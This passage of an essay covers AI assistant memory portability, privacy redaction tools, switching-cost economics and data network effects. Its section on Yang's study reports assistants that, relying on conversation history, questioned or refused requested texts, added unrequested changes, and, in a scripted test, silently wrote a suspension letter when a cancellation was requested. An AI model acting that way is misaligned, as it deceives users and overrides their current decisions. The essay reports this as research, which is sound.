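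Many of these replies depend on whether the user can choose what she takes. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, built a free tool called Selective Memory to show that this is possible. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, a user exports her chats from ChatGPT or Claude and opens the file in the tool, which uses keyword and pattern rules to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. She decides which conversations to keep and what to redact, and the tool produces a clean file for the new service. The tool runs on her own device, so she doesn't have to show her chats to another company to protect them.

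The Center calls it a demonstration meant to prompt the large AI companies to act. It currently requires the user to install the programming language Python and review conversations one by one. Among Zaman and Hoque's participants, the median user had 75 conversations and a quarter had more than 200, so reviewing them all would take a long time.

Keyword rules are fast, private and easy to inspect, but they match words without regard to meaning. A rule that looks for "diagnosis" or "medication" would miss "I fainted on the tram again" and would flag a diabetes leaflet that the translator was working on for a client. Zaman and Hoque ran into this problem when they searched for requests to save a memory. Loose matching treated "do you remember the news?" as a command, while strict matching missed requests with obvious typos.

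Some information is sensitive only in combination. One chat may mention a user's street, another her gym, and a third the two weeks she will be in Lisbon. None of these details would need redacting alone, but a burglar could combine them to work out when her home is likely to be empty. Sensitivity also varies by place. Slachmuijlder points out that ethnicity, religion or attendance at a protest can be far more dangerous to reveal in Goma or Aleppo than the tool's categories reflect. Because the code is open, local groups could add their own rules.

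A language model could catch more by reading for meaning. It would have to run locally, because sending it the chats over the internet would defeat the purpose. Zaman and Hoque's model ran locally but needed a computing cluster, though smaller models might be good enough.

Dash and colleagues tried to prevent sensitive notes from being created. Their Attribution Shield rewrites a question so that it no longer describes the person asking it, for example by changing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 questions, GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the rewrites less revealing than the originals. Less information could then leak, and users would have less to redact when moving. But the assistant would also remember less, and a user who wants help over several months may prefer one that knows she is trying to quit.

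### The value of a fresh start

Some people would be better off leaving their assistant's memory of them behind when they switch. Dorri and Zwick argue that ordinary relationships depend on mutual forgetting. Both sides lose track of old quarrels and embarrassments, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. Kolpakov's *The AI right to unlearn* describes the European right to be forgotten as a person's authority to decide when the past stops defining the present. Gaertner contrasts a log with a friend, who forgets, misremembers and checks in.

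The need is greatest when a note records a temporary state as a permanent one. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT condensed temporary symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. If someone asked about poor sleep during a bad month, her imported memory could label her an insomniac. Importing nothing would remove the label, but she would also lose everything else the old assistant had remembered.

But an assistant that forgets can hurt people. Tech Policy Press' *Forget Me, Forget Me Not* describes a hypothetical user who ends up in hospital after eating a spring roll with peanut sauce because an agent had no record of their food allergy. Other people would lose something they value for its own sake. One person interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, had been attached to a single role-play character for six or seven years and had used four different services.

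A sensible compromise is to keep the archive privately, start the new assistant empty and add things as they become relevant. The translator might restore her clients' glossaries on the first day and never restore the advice she asked for after a break-up. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) describes a suitable tool, an open-source program from the company Fabric that turns exported chats into usable context on the user's own computer. The translator needs to be able to export her archive to do this, so a right to export serves people who want a fresh start as well as those who want continuity. Existing import prompts discourage this approach. With Anthropic's, for example, the user asks the old assistant to leave nothing out.

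### When the past overrides the present

Accurate memories can also cause problems if an assistant gives them too much weight. In *Before Bringing It Up*, one AI companion interrupted a life-or-death role-play scene to soothe the user because it remembered their fear of thunder.

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies a more serious version, in which an assistant treats its understanding of a user as a reason to override the user's current request. Yang calls this relational schema lock-in. Despite the name, it is unrelated to switching costs and could affect a user who is free to leave.

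To test it, Yang had six models talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior engineer called Alex. In some runs the executive kept defending the decision, then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In others he came to regret it, then asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return. The models wrote the requested text in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 did so in all 45 of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4, and in the rest it usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. When Yang made the same requests with no earlier conversation, the five models tested complied all 130 times, so the earlier conversation was what made models hold back.

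Compliance could be misleading too. Of the 197 texts, 71 contained changes that nobody had asked for, such as an added apology.

Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people in the United States, using a scripted assistant. Each participant worked with it on a letter supporting an investment in a fictional start-up, later decided to withdraw the money, and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without telling them so. Forty-five sent it, including 11 who said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. In a comparison group that received the cancellation letter they had asked for, 53 of 60 sent it. The people with the altered letter did not rate the assistant as any more inclined to question their decision.

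Some of those 45 may have been content with a suspension, since 43% of the comparison group also said at the end that they preferred one. The 11 are the clearer evidence, and they suggest users can't be relied on to notice when an assistant acts on their old wishes.

It is unclear whether portability would carry this fault to a new assistant. Yang's models had the whole history in one long conversation, and Yang lists memory that persists between conversations as untested. An import is usually a much shorter account of discussions the new model took no part in, and both differences might weaken the effect. But a bare entry such as "has firmly decided against rehiring Alex" leaves out the doubts the executive expressed along the way, which could make a change of mind look more like a mistake.

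The receiving model probably matters more than the memory. When Yang asked the models for their opinion, 268 of 270 replies took a position based on the earlier conversation, including all 45 from GPT-5.5, which had never withheld anything. Nearly every model had formed a view of the executive, but they differed in whether they acted on it without being asked. A user who moved the same history from GPT-5.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 might therefore have met resistance for the first time. Both models are now several months old, and their successors may behave differently.

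Users sometimes want an assistant to defer to what they said in the past. One programmer in Yang's collection of public reports had told an assistant at the start of a project never to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for a complete piece, it refused, and he was delighted. He would want that rule to move with him, but he might not want to bring along an inference by the assistant that he gives up easily. A plain list of memories mixes the two, so an export that marked each entry as an instruction or an inference, with its date, would give the next assistant some basis for treating them differently. Yang's method could test whether this works by giving several assistants the same imported memory, with and without the labels, and having the user change her mind.

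## Switching costs: what holds users to an assistant

The translator can have good reason to stay with one assistant even when another is the better product. Suppose assistant A, which she has used for a year, is worth $7 a month to her, plus $3 for what it remembers. Assistant B, with no memory of her, would be worth $8. If both cost the same, she stays with A, because it is worth $10 to her in total. Someone choosing between them for the first time would take B.

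Now suppose she can transfer a share *f* of the memory's value. B is then worth 8 + 3*f* dollars, which exceeds $10 only if *f* is more than two thirds. If she can transfer 50%, B is worth $9.50 and she stays, but at 80% it is worth $10.40 and she moves.

Prices and effort shift that threshold. If *E* is the one-off effort of moving, valued in dollars, and *T* is the number of months she expects to use B, she gains by moving when:

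*f > (2 + monthly price of B − monthly price of A + E/T) ÷ 3*

If B is $1 a month cheaper and moving takes no effort, she gains by switching as long as the transfer keeps just over a third of the value. If the prices are equal but she values the afternoon spent moving at $12 and expects to stay a year, the effort costs her $1 a month. Even a perfect copy would then only make her indifferent, so B's developer would do better to make the move quicker than to make the copy more faithful.

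The formula assumes that B never learns anything more about her. Suppose instead that she transfers nothing, but after three months B knows her as well as A did. She loses $2 a month for three months and then gains $1 a month, so she breaks even nine months after switching. If she expects to use B for years, she should switch even without a transfer. But this market changes quickly, and within nine months a third assistant might be better than both.

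Dorri and Zwick suggest that when an assistant's memory includes intimate disclosures or relationship troubles, leaving is hard psychologically as well as practically. They propose that such switching costs raise the leading firms' market share over time and that portability weakens this effect, though they don't measure either.

### Cheap at first, dearer later

A company that expects its users to stay has a reason to spend money to win them. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) sets out the simplest version of this theory, in which two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods. Neither firm can promise in the first period what it will charge in the second, and the customer pays a switching cost *s* if she changes firm.

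1. In the second period, serving her costs either firm *c₂*. The rival can't profitably charge less than that, so her current firm can charge just under *c₂ + s* and keep her.
2. Both firms foresee this profit in the first period, when serving her costs *c₁*. They compete for it until the first price has fallen to *c₁ − s*.
3. Over the two periods she pays *c₁ + c₂*, exactly what she would have paid with no switching cost.

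If serving a user costs the firm $10 per period and switching would cost her $6, she pays $4 in the first period and $16 in the second. Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern a bargain followed by a "ripoff", but in this simple case she is no worse off overall, because the firm's $6 profit in the second period only offsets the $6 discount it gave her in the first.

In practice, early discounts often don't make up for the higher prices customers pay later. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the example of a printer sold below cost that needs expensive ink. People buy a better printer than they need and print too little with it. Firms may also spend the profit they expect from later sales on marketing, which does nothing to compensate the customers who later pay more. And once each firm has its own settled customers, it may find it easier to charge them more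 than to compete for its rival's customers.

A firm that has to charge old and new customers the same price faces a trade-off. A high price earns more from existing customers, who are unlikely to leave, while a low price attracts new customers who will be profitable later. Firms with many existing customers tend to favour the high price, which Klemperer calls the "fat-cat" effect, so a newcomer can undercut them for first-time buyers. Switching costs can therefore help a small entrant while making entry much harder for one that needs to win over the incumbent's customers. An AI developer that needs millions of users to cover its training costs is likely to face the harder task once most people who want an assistant have one.

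Theory alone can't settle whether switching costs raise or lower prices. Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs more often raise prices. *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) reviews newer models that give more weight to the competition for new customers. In some of these models, switching costs lower prices.

Many people pay nothing for an assistant, so what matters to them is usage limits and advertising rather than price. A developer can attract users with generous free use, then tighten the limits or add advertising later. The ads that OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in 2026 fit this pattern, but running the models is expensive, and OpenAI might have introduced ads even if users could leave without losing anything.

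### What happened when phone numbers became portable

*Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* (Viard, 2007) studies the American market for toll-free telephone numbers, which offers an unusually direct test of this question. Businesses print these numbers, all of which began with 800 at the time, on their stationery and advertisements. Until May 1993, a business that changed telephone companies also had to change its number. A new routing system then let it keep the number.

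Regulators required the telephone companies to charge new and existing customers the same price, and in that case the theory does not firmly predict whether prices would fall once customers were free to leave. Prices could even have risen, because each new customer was then worth less to the company that won it, so companies had less reason to offer discounts. Competition for new customers also matters more in a growing market, and this one was growing fast, with nearly nine times as many toll-free minutes in 1999 as in 1985.

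Viard found that prices fell by about 14% for the average toll-free customer, after accounting for changes in the companies' costs. Much of the evidence comes from 219 contracts that AT&T, the long-established market leader, issued or revised for large businesses between 1990 and 1994. Portability had no significant effect on prices in the contracts that included no toll-free service, which makes it less likely that some other change in the telephone business explains the fall. AT&T cut prices most on its larger contracts and began cutting before portability took effect, presumably because customers already expected to be able to leave soon.

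AT&T had opposed portability. According to Viard's 2001 draft of the study, the technology was available in 1987, but a court ruling that it belonged to AT&T delayed the change by six years.

Mobile numbers became portable in November 2003. Chen and colleagues found that average monthly charges fell by 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract. Portability arrived in all the major markets at once, so unlike Viard, they had no unaffected group for comparison. Their results on quality are perhaps more relevant to assistants. Verizon, which had the best service in their data, and AT&T, which had the worst, cut prices by nearly the same percentage. Verizon's average market share then rose by 1.3 percentage points, while AT&T's fell by 4.2. Some customers had apparently been putting up with poor service to keep their numbers. People who use a free assistant have no bill to reduce, but portability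 could help them move to a better one.

Unlike a phone number, an assistant's memory works less well after it is moved, so a rule that merely allowed people to move it might have a much smaller effect than these two rules did.

### Other reasons to stay

A large market share doesn't show that switching costs are high. Besides lock-in and simply liking ChatGPT better, the translator could have several other reasons for still using it next year:

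- **Habit:** she opens ChatGPT without thinking about the alternatives.
- **Inattention:** she meant to move in the spring and never got round to it.
- **A default:** ChatGPT came with her computer, or a client pays for it.
- **A mistaken belief:** she thinks Claude is worse than it is, perhaps because she last tried it two years ago.

A better import tool would directly help a user only if she is locked in, and would do nothing for a user who stays because she has forgotten that she meant to leave.

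*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists chat history among the switching costs that protect American AI companies from cheaper rivals. Its evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the text there, although they cost around six times as much as open models, which reached about 90% of their performance. The paper attributes this premium to reliability, integration and the avoidance of migration costs. But changing models is relatively easy on OpenRouter, so the figures seem better evidence that customers will pay a lot for reliability and the last 10% of performance. They show little about how hard it would be for someone with a year of memories in a chat app to switch.

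*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58%, Gemini for 25%, Claude for 7% and Microsoft's Copilot for 4%. Although few relied mainly on Claude or Copilot, 34% had used Claude in the past month and 35% had used Copilot.

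Four in five users had tried a second assistant. About 43% used different main assistants for different kinds of task, which Zou treats as evidence that people rely on more than one. Claude was the main coding assistant for 33% of people, close to ChatGPT's 39%. Someone who codes with Claude and writes letters with ChatGPT avoids the switching cost, because neither task requires the other assistant's memory.

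Zou also asked how far various reasons explained people's choice of assistant. Compared with other assistants' main users, Claude's gave the lowest score to habit (3.3 out of 5) and the highest to product fit (4.0), while Gemini's gave the lowest to switching costs (2.9). People evidently see both habit and switching costs as part of the explanation, but their ratings can't show how many would leave if there were no switching costs.

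The survey has other limits. Its participants came from Prolific, an online panel of people who take paid surveys, and they may be more willing than most to try new software. Zou weighted the answers by age and education to match American AI users. Weighting them to match all American adults instead would have lowered ChatGPT's share to 52% and raised Gemini's to 31%. Zou works for Profound, a company that sells analysis of how brands appear in AI answers. Most importantly, Zou surveyed people only once and acknowledges that the results can't show whether people use an assistant because it suits them or out of habit.

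### Paying people to try Bing

An experiment can separate them. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, investigated why about 90% of web searches go through Google. In spring 2024 they recruited American desktop users to install a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. Of the 2,354 who installed it, 1,461 remained in the final analysis. The researchers randomly assigned the 96% of participants who searched mostly on Google to several groups.

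They asked the first group which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. This made everyone pay attention and removed almost all the effort of switching. Only 1.2% chose Bing. If inertia alone had been keeping people on Google, many more should have left. Among the few participants who started on Bing, 14% switched to Google.

The researchers offered to pay a second group to use Bing for two weeks and then asked them to choose a search engine. Of those offered $10, 58% switched, and a third of those who switched kept Bing after the payments ended. At the end of the two-month study, Bing had 22% of the whole group's searches, including those by people who refused the money, compared with 2.5% in the group that had only made a choice. Asked why they had stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

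A third group was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, with no reminder to change back, and four in five accepted. Two months later, Bing still had 46% of the searches made by those who had switched. Of those still using Bing who answered a final survey, 38% said they wanted to keep it, while 42% had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

Larger payments raised Bing's share less than one might expect. While the payments lasted, it was 31% among people offered $1, 64% among those offered $10 and 74% among those offered $25. Many people were nearly indifferent between the two search engines, and a minority were strongly attached to Google.

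Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate how much each cause mattered. The cost of switching came out at less than a cent per fortnight. About 34% of users, however, never paid attention to the choice at all. The researchers then estimated how various changes would affect the market:

| Change | Google's share of desktop searches on Google and Bing | Gain or loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
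| None | 88.9% | – |
| Chrome users choose a search engine when they install the browser | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Everyone knows how good both search engines are | 79.7% | +$0.32 |
| No switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |

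Making Bing the default everywhere would move the most users to it, but it would leave many inattentive people with a search engine they like less. Making it the default only for a trial period would avoid most of that harm, because people would then choose after using both.

The estimate for data sharing combines two findings. In Bing's records of 43,991 new search terms, results improved as more people searched for a term, but each extra search helped less. With all of Google's data, the share of searches in which people clicked Bing's top result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. Users also responded weakly to quality. When the researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, they rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The true effect could be anything from zero to about nine points. Even at the top of that range, data sharing mattered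 far less than removing the other obstacles.

The researchers call the data-sharing estimate speculative because it depends on strong assumptions and on search terms that were new to Bing. The experiment also left out phones, where changing a default may be harder. Microsoft supplied the search records, three of the five authors used to work at Microsoft Research, and another has consulted for Google in litigation.

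### From search engines to assistants

Of these results, the tiny switching cost is the least likely to apply to assistants. Bing can answer a search well without knowing what the person searched for last year, but an assistant with no memory of the translator may get the spelling in her letters wrong. A choice screen that offered her Claude would not give Claude that memory.

Inattention probably carries over to AI assistants. Someone with a monthly subscription can stay for a year without deciding to. Defaults matter too, particularly at work. In Zou's survey, only 28% of Copilot users on paid plans paid for the plan themselves, and the rest got it through an employer or school.

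The lesson about experience is harder to apply to assistants. Most of their users have already tried a second one, while most Google users in the experiment knew little about Bing. But assistants change every few months, so that experience may be out of date. Zou found that 76% of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. This resembles the improvement in Bing's ratings after people used it, but Zou's survey can't rule out that people who already trusted Claude were more likely to start using it.

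Memory also makes a trial less informative. After two weeks with Bing, a person knows roughly how good Bing is. The translator learned much less from her afternoon with a rival assistant, because the assistant didn't know her clients. If she had first imported the memory from her old assistant, she would have been judging something closer to what she would have after six months of use. Portability might matter even to people who face low switching costs, because it lets them find out which assistant they prefer.

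A similar experiment on assistants could test this. Researchers would pay ChatGPT users to try Claude for two weeks, give half of them an imported memory, and see how many in each half stayed. If many more stayed in the half with imported memory, that would show that memory had been keeping people from switching. If few stayed in either half, satisfaction with ChatGPT would be the more likely explanation.

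### The QuitGPT boycott

In early 2026, a boycott campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT for political reasons, and some of those who left moved to Claude. This shows that some users could leave despite ChatGPT's memory, but it is weak evidence that leaving was easy.

In the earlier example, A was worth $10 a month and B was worth $8 without a transfer. Suppose a user objects so strongly to A's developer that she would pay $3 a month to avoid it. A is then worth $7 to her, so she switches to B and loses her saved memory. Another user with the same memory and no objection stays. A boycott attracts people with unusually strong reasons to leave, so their departure is weak evidence of the switching costs of those who remain.

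Anthropic's import tool was also on its website by 5 March. People had a new reason to leave and an easier way to do it at nearly the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the tool contributed. Offering one was still a sensible move for a smaller company. Firms have long paid new customers to switch, and a free import tool similarly encourages switching by reducing the work involved.

In Zou's survey, about three months later, ChatGPT was still the main assistant for more than eight times as many people as Claude. Without an earlier round of the same survey, that figure can't be used to measure how much the boycott changed the market. Counts of cancelled subscriptions or deleted apps would also be incomplete evidence of switching, since someone can cancel a paid plan and keep using the free one, or delete the app and use the website. Better evidence would come from following the same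 people for several months and recording whether they imported anything, which assistant they used for each task, and whether they went back to their old assistant.

### Letting an agent do the work

An AI agent could take on the effort of moving to another assistant. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that AI is driving the cost of carrying out any measurable task towards zero. The paper doesn't discuss switching assistants, but much of that work seems measurable. The translator's agent might export her chats, extract each client's preferences, load them into Claude and cancel her old subscription. It could also have Claude redo some of last year's letters and compare the results with the versions she sent.

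In the example, this would cut the $12 of effort to almost nothing and bring the threshold back to two thirds. It might also raise fidelity, because an agent could read every old conversation about a client instead of a one-line summary.

The same argument suggests a limit, because Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of checking work to fall much more slowly than the cost of doing it, since checking takes human time and experience. They think the data that will best protect a company is its record of what experts rejected and why, such as corrections on a draft. The translator's corrections are a small record of this kind. Her agent can copy them in minutes, but only she knows whether it has interpreted them correctly. If she doesn't check, a client may be the first to notice a mistake.

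Agents could have a larger effect on inattention, which mattered far more than effort in the search experiment. The translator is unlikely to compare assistants every month, but an agent could do it for her and tell her when switching became worthwhile. The agent would need access to her old account. Open banking rules in some countries already require banks to give such access to apps that a customer has authorised, but an assistant's developer may have no such duty and could block automated exports.

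If enough people used agents in this way, developers would have less reason to offer early discounts. In the two-period model, the first price is low only because the customer will pay more later, so easy switching removes both the discount and the later increase. Free plans might become less generous as a result.

Some company also has to supply the agent. If that company is OpenAI, the agent may be less likely to recommend Claude. An independent supplier would gradually collect the most complete record of the translator's work and preferences, and she may find its agent harder to replace than either assistant.

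## How user data can feed back into a better product

An import tool would help the translator leave an assistant that had fallen behind, but it couldn't give a newer company everything it lacks. ChatGPT may write good letters partly because OpenAI has learned from millions of other people's letters, and her own record doesn't include what it learned from them.

### Learning from everyone and learning from one person

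*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes across-user learning, in which a product improves using data pooled from all its users, from within-user learning, in which it improves for one person using that person's data. Google Maps learns across users when it predicts traffic from the movements of all its drivers. Better predictions attract more drivers, whose movements improve the predictions further. A Nest thermostat learns within one user when it learns its owner's preferred temperature.

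Assistants can learn in both ways. When a chatbot shows two replies and asks which is better, its developer can use many people's answers to train the next model. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) lists such choices, along with thumbs-up buttons and users' edits, among the ways chatbot developers had strengthened their feedback loops. One kind of learning can also happen without the other. If a company buys a customised version of ChatGPT and OpenAI keeps that company's data out of its general models, the assistant can improve for the company's employees but not for other users.

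An ordinary network effect requires no learning at all. A messaging app is worth more to the translator when her clients use it, simply because she wants to reach them. To tell the three mechanisms apart, imagine that everyone else stops using the product overnight:

| Mechanism | What makes the product better for her | If everyone else left | If she took her memory to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
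| Ordinary network effect | Other people she can reach | It would lose most of its value | The other people would stay behind |
| Across-user learning | Data from all users, past and present | It would stay as good but stop improving this way | The rival would gain almost nothing |
| Within-user learning | Her own data | Nothing would change | The rival would gain whatever survived the move |

The last column shows why portable memory weakens only the within-user loop. What a developer has learned from all its users, such as Gemini's skill at finding licence plates, stays with the developer, whether in the model's weights, the harness or the engineers' knowledge of how to train the next model.

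A later article for policymakers, *Data-enabled learning* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021), argues that people often overrate data by confusing it with network effects. A rival that lacks data can buy it or design better algorithms, whereas a new messaging app has no substitute for users. A company may also have little left to learn after relatively few customers, and it has to keep paying people to clean the data and improve the algorithms. These are good reasons to doubt that data alone makes a leader unbeatable. The argument about substitutes is weaker where the data is unique, an exception Hagiu allows but considers rare. Hundreds of millions of private conversations with an assistant might be unique in this sense.

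### How an entrant can win with less data

Hagiu and Wright use a model to work out when a data lead is decisive. A product is worth *s + f(N)* to each user, where *s* is its value without user data and *f(N)* is the value the company has added by learning from *N* periods of sales. Past a threshold, more data adds nothing. An incumbent and an entrant compete on price in every period, indefinitely, and users choose whichever gives them more value for money.

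Suppose the incumbent's product has *s* = $5. The incumbent has finished learning, which added $4, so its product offers $9 of value. The entrant has a better design, with *s* = $6, but no data. Its product gains $1 of value for each period in which it serves the users, up to $4. Both companies spend $4 per user per period.

The incumbent can't profitably charge less than its $4 cost, which would leave users $5 better off. The entrant has to match that from the start:

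| Period | Value of the entrant's product | Value of the incumbent's product | Entrant's price | Entrant's profit per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 | $9 | $1 | −$3 |
| 2 | $7 | $9 | $2 | −$2 |
| 3 | $8 | $9 | $3 | −$1 |
| 4 | $9 | $9 | $4 | $0 |
| 5 onwards | $10 | $9 | $5 | +$1 |

Whether this is worth doing depends on the discount factor *d*, the value today of a dollar received one period from now. Adding up the last column gives the entrant's net advantage:

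*−3 − 2d − d² + d⁴/(1 − d)*

The final term is the $1 profit from the fifth period onwards. At *d* = 0.9, the total is about +$0.95, so the entrant takes the whole market despite starting with no data. At *d* = 0.8, the total is −$3.19, and the incumbent keeps everyone. The break-even point is at *d* ≈ 0.888.

A patient entrant wins because it discounts later profits very little, so it can afford to charge low prices now to earn them. The incumbent has already learned all it can, so it has no such gains to invest in. More generally, Hagiu and Wright show that the winner is the company whose product would create more total value over time, including the value of what it has yet to learn. Once a company wins a period, its lead grows, so it wins every later period too.

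This contradicts the strong form of the data feedback claim, that newer firms can't catch up however good their ideas. But entry still isn't easy. If the entrant's design were only as good as the incumbent's, with *s* = $5, it would take four periods to catch up and would never get ahead. To get ahead, the entrant also needs the incumbent's learning to stop. If the incumbent could gain another $1 from data, the entrant would at best match it.

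Several other assumptions matter for AI developers:

- **Money for early losses.** The entrant loses $6 per user before it earns anything, or $60 million for ten million users. If investors demand high returns because the plan is risky, *d* falls and the plan may fail on that account alone.
- **Fixed costs.** The model has none, but training a large AI model is expensive. A net gain of $0.95 per user leaves only $9.5 million from ten million users to pay for it.
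- **Speed.** The entrant learns from the whole market at once. If each $1 improvement took two periods instead of one, its net advantage at *d* = 0.9 would be −$5.72.
- **A stable future.** If there is a one-in-ten chance each period that some new technology ends this contest, a discount factor of 0.98 is effectively 0.88, which is just too low.

Speed can also help the entrant. If a period is a month instead of a year, *d* might be 0.99, and the same calculation gives an advantage of about $90 per user.

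### Users' share of the value

In this basic model the market outcome is efficient, meaning that the company that creates the most total value wins. Efficiency doesn't determine who gets that value. At *d* = 0.9, users are $5 better off in every period, even after the value of the entrant's product rises from $6 to $10, because the entrant raises its price by the same amount. At *d* = 0.8, the entrant won't sell below its $4 cost, so it can offer users only $2 of net value, and the incumbent keeps them while charging $7. A credible rival makes each user $3 better off per period, whether or not anyone benefits from the data.

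The efficiency result also depends on prices, so it may not hold in a market where many people pay nothing. Suppose both products are free and all the learning is across users. Each person picks the incumbent's product, worth $9 to them, over the entrant's, worth $6, because their own use would barely affect how fast the entrant improves. The entrant therefore never gets the data it needs to create the product worth $10.

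With within-user learning, the efficient company can win even if everything is free. The translator would know that three worse periods with the entrant lead to better ones from the fifth onwards, and she would get the whole benefit herself, so at *d* = 0.9 she would switch. A developer of a free assistant can also offer something close to a negative price, such as more generous usage limits, to persuade people to tolerate its early versions.

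Within-user learning creates a switching cost that grows each period, even though no one sets a fee for leaving. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) calls the same effect "learning-based lock-in" when it occurs in companies that adapt a supplier's model to their own work. These companies gain experience that is partly specific to the incumbent's model, so they have a reason to stay even if an entrant charges no more.

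In Hagiu and Wright's model, this kind of lock-in is less profitable for the leader than across-user learning, an advantage that portability can't remove. A user who thinks ahead knows that staying will weaken her bargaining position later, so she demands a better price now. With across-user learning, her own choice doesn't affect the companies' relative strength, so she has no reason to hold out for a discount.

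### When users have to guess what others will do

In the cases so far, nobody needs to predict anyone else's choice. Users do need to when the two kinds of learning occur together, as they do in assistants, because each user wants to build up her memory with the company that will learn most from everybody else.

Suppose two free assistants both start with no data. Learning from the whole market can add $2 per period to either one, and a user's own memory can add $3 after one period of use. If everyone expects everyone else to choose assistant A, B wins under Hagiu and Wright's formula only if its design is better by at least *d* times the smaller of these amounts, which is $1.80 at *d* = 0.9. If B is only $1.50 better, it loses, although all users would be happier if they chose it together.

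Hagiu and Wright don't model portable memory, but their formula can be used to estimate its effect. If 80% of the value of a memory can move, only $0.60 is tied to one company, and the threshold falls to $0.54, so B now wins. Any user can try B for a period and go back with little loss, so the belief that nobody will leave is no longer self-fulfilling.

This is a benefit of portability beyond the saving to each person who moves, though it has limits. A company that has already learned from millions of people keeps that lead. Even without within-user learning, expectations can favour the incumbent if a product improves while people are using it and they have to guess which one most others will join. That problem disappears if people don't think this far ahead, and Hagiu and Wright suspect that many don't, because users can't easily see a product learning from data. Someone choosing an assistant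 may just compare a few answers instead of asking what her friends will use, as she would with a games console. The model is also limited to people who use one assistant at a time, whereas four in five of the people Zou surveyed had tried a second.

### A market that tips to one company

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a much gloomier conclusion. In their model, user data lowers the cost of improving a product. Two companies take turns to invest, prices are fixed, and each company's revenue depends on its share of users. Improving quality by an amount *x* costs:

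*γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)*

Here *D* is the company's share of users in the previous period, *γ* measures how hard improvement is in general, and *α* measures how much data helps. Prüfer and Schottmüller use *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.4 in an illustration. With these values, an improvement of half a unit costs 0.165 for a company with 80% of users and 0.285 for a company with 20%. The smaller company pays 73% more for the same improvement, so it invests less and loses users, which raises its costs again.

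Over a long enough period, this market tips for almost any starting difference in quality. One company ends up with every user, at least in the periods when it is its turn to invest, and the other never regains the lead. Both then have little reason to improve. The trailing company knows that the leader could match any improvement more cheaply, and the leader knows this too, so it can spend less on improving its product.

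Patience has almost the reverse effect here. The losing company in the illustration keeps winning back a few users when the companies ignore the future entirely, but when they care about it even moderately, the leader invests enough to drive its rival out and then stops investing.

Hagiu and Wright's market also ends up with a single company, since all their users want the same thing. They disagree with Prüfer and Schottmüller about whether a better company can take over from a worse one, largely because of two differences in their assumptions. First, Hagiu and Wright's incumbent reaches a limit to what it can learn, which gives others time to catch up. Prüfer and Schottmüller put no upper limit on quality, though they acknowledge that a limit would let the smaller company catch up. Second, Prüfer and Schottmüller's companies can't cut prices to win users, so an entrant can't use the plan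 from the earlier example.

Neither set of assumptions fits assistants exactly. Their quality has kept rising, with no sign of a ceiling, which resembles Prüfer and Schottmüller's model. But it is less clear that having more users makes each improvement much cheaper, because developers have many other ways to improve a model. If the effect is small, *α* is close to zero and the market has almost no tendency to tip. The size of the effect is an empirical question that can't be settled from either model. The market has evidently not tipped so far, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all made substantial changes to memory in 2026, though this doesn't rule out tipping later.

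Prüfer and Schottmüller also consider "connected markets", where data from one product makes it cheaper to improve another. A company that dominates one market can enter a second and take it over, and perhaps then a third. Google's use of data from Gmail, Photos and Search in Gemini is a plausible example. Such a company can be new to assistants and still have a great deal of data about potential users, which a start-up would lack.

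### Making the leader share its data

If the leader's advantage comes from data, an obvious remedy is to require it to share that data with its competitor. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, sharing gives both companies the same costs, so the half-unit improvement costs either of them 0.125. The market then stops tipping, and both can keep investing. The effect on welfare is ambiguous because two companies now pay for similar improvements, but their numerical results suggest that sharing does more good than harm when data matters a lot.

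In Hagiu and Wright's model, the entrant sells at a loss partly to get data. If it expects to receive the incumbent's data anyway, it has less reason to offer those low prices, even before any data is shared.

Return to the entrant with the $6 product, and suppose a regulator will certainly make the incumbent share its data after the first period, giving the entrant its full $4 of learning at once. The outcome depends on what would have happened without the rule:

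- **At *d* = 0.8**, the incumbent would have kept the market forever, leaving users $2 better off per period. With sharing they still get $2 in the first period, but $5 in every period after that.
- **At *d* = 0.9**, the entrant would have won anyway and users would have had $5 from the start. With sharing, the entrant no longer bothers to sell below cost in the first period. The incumbent can charge $7, and users lose $3 once. The entrant's expected profit rises from $0.95 to $9 per user.

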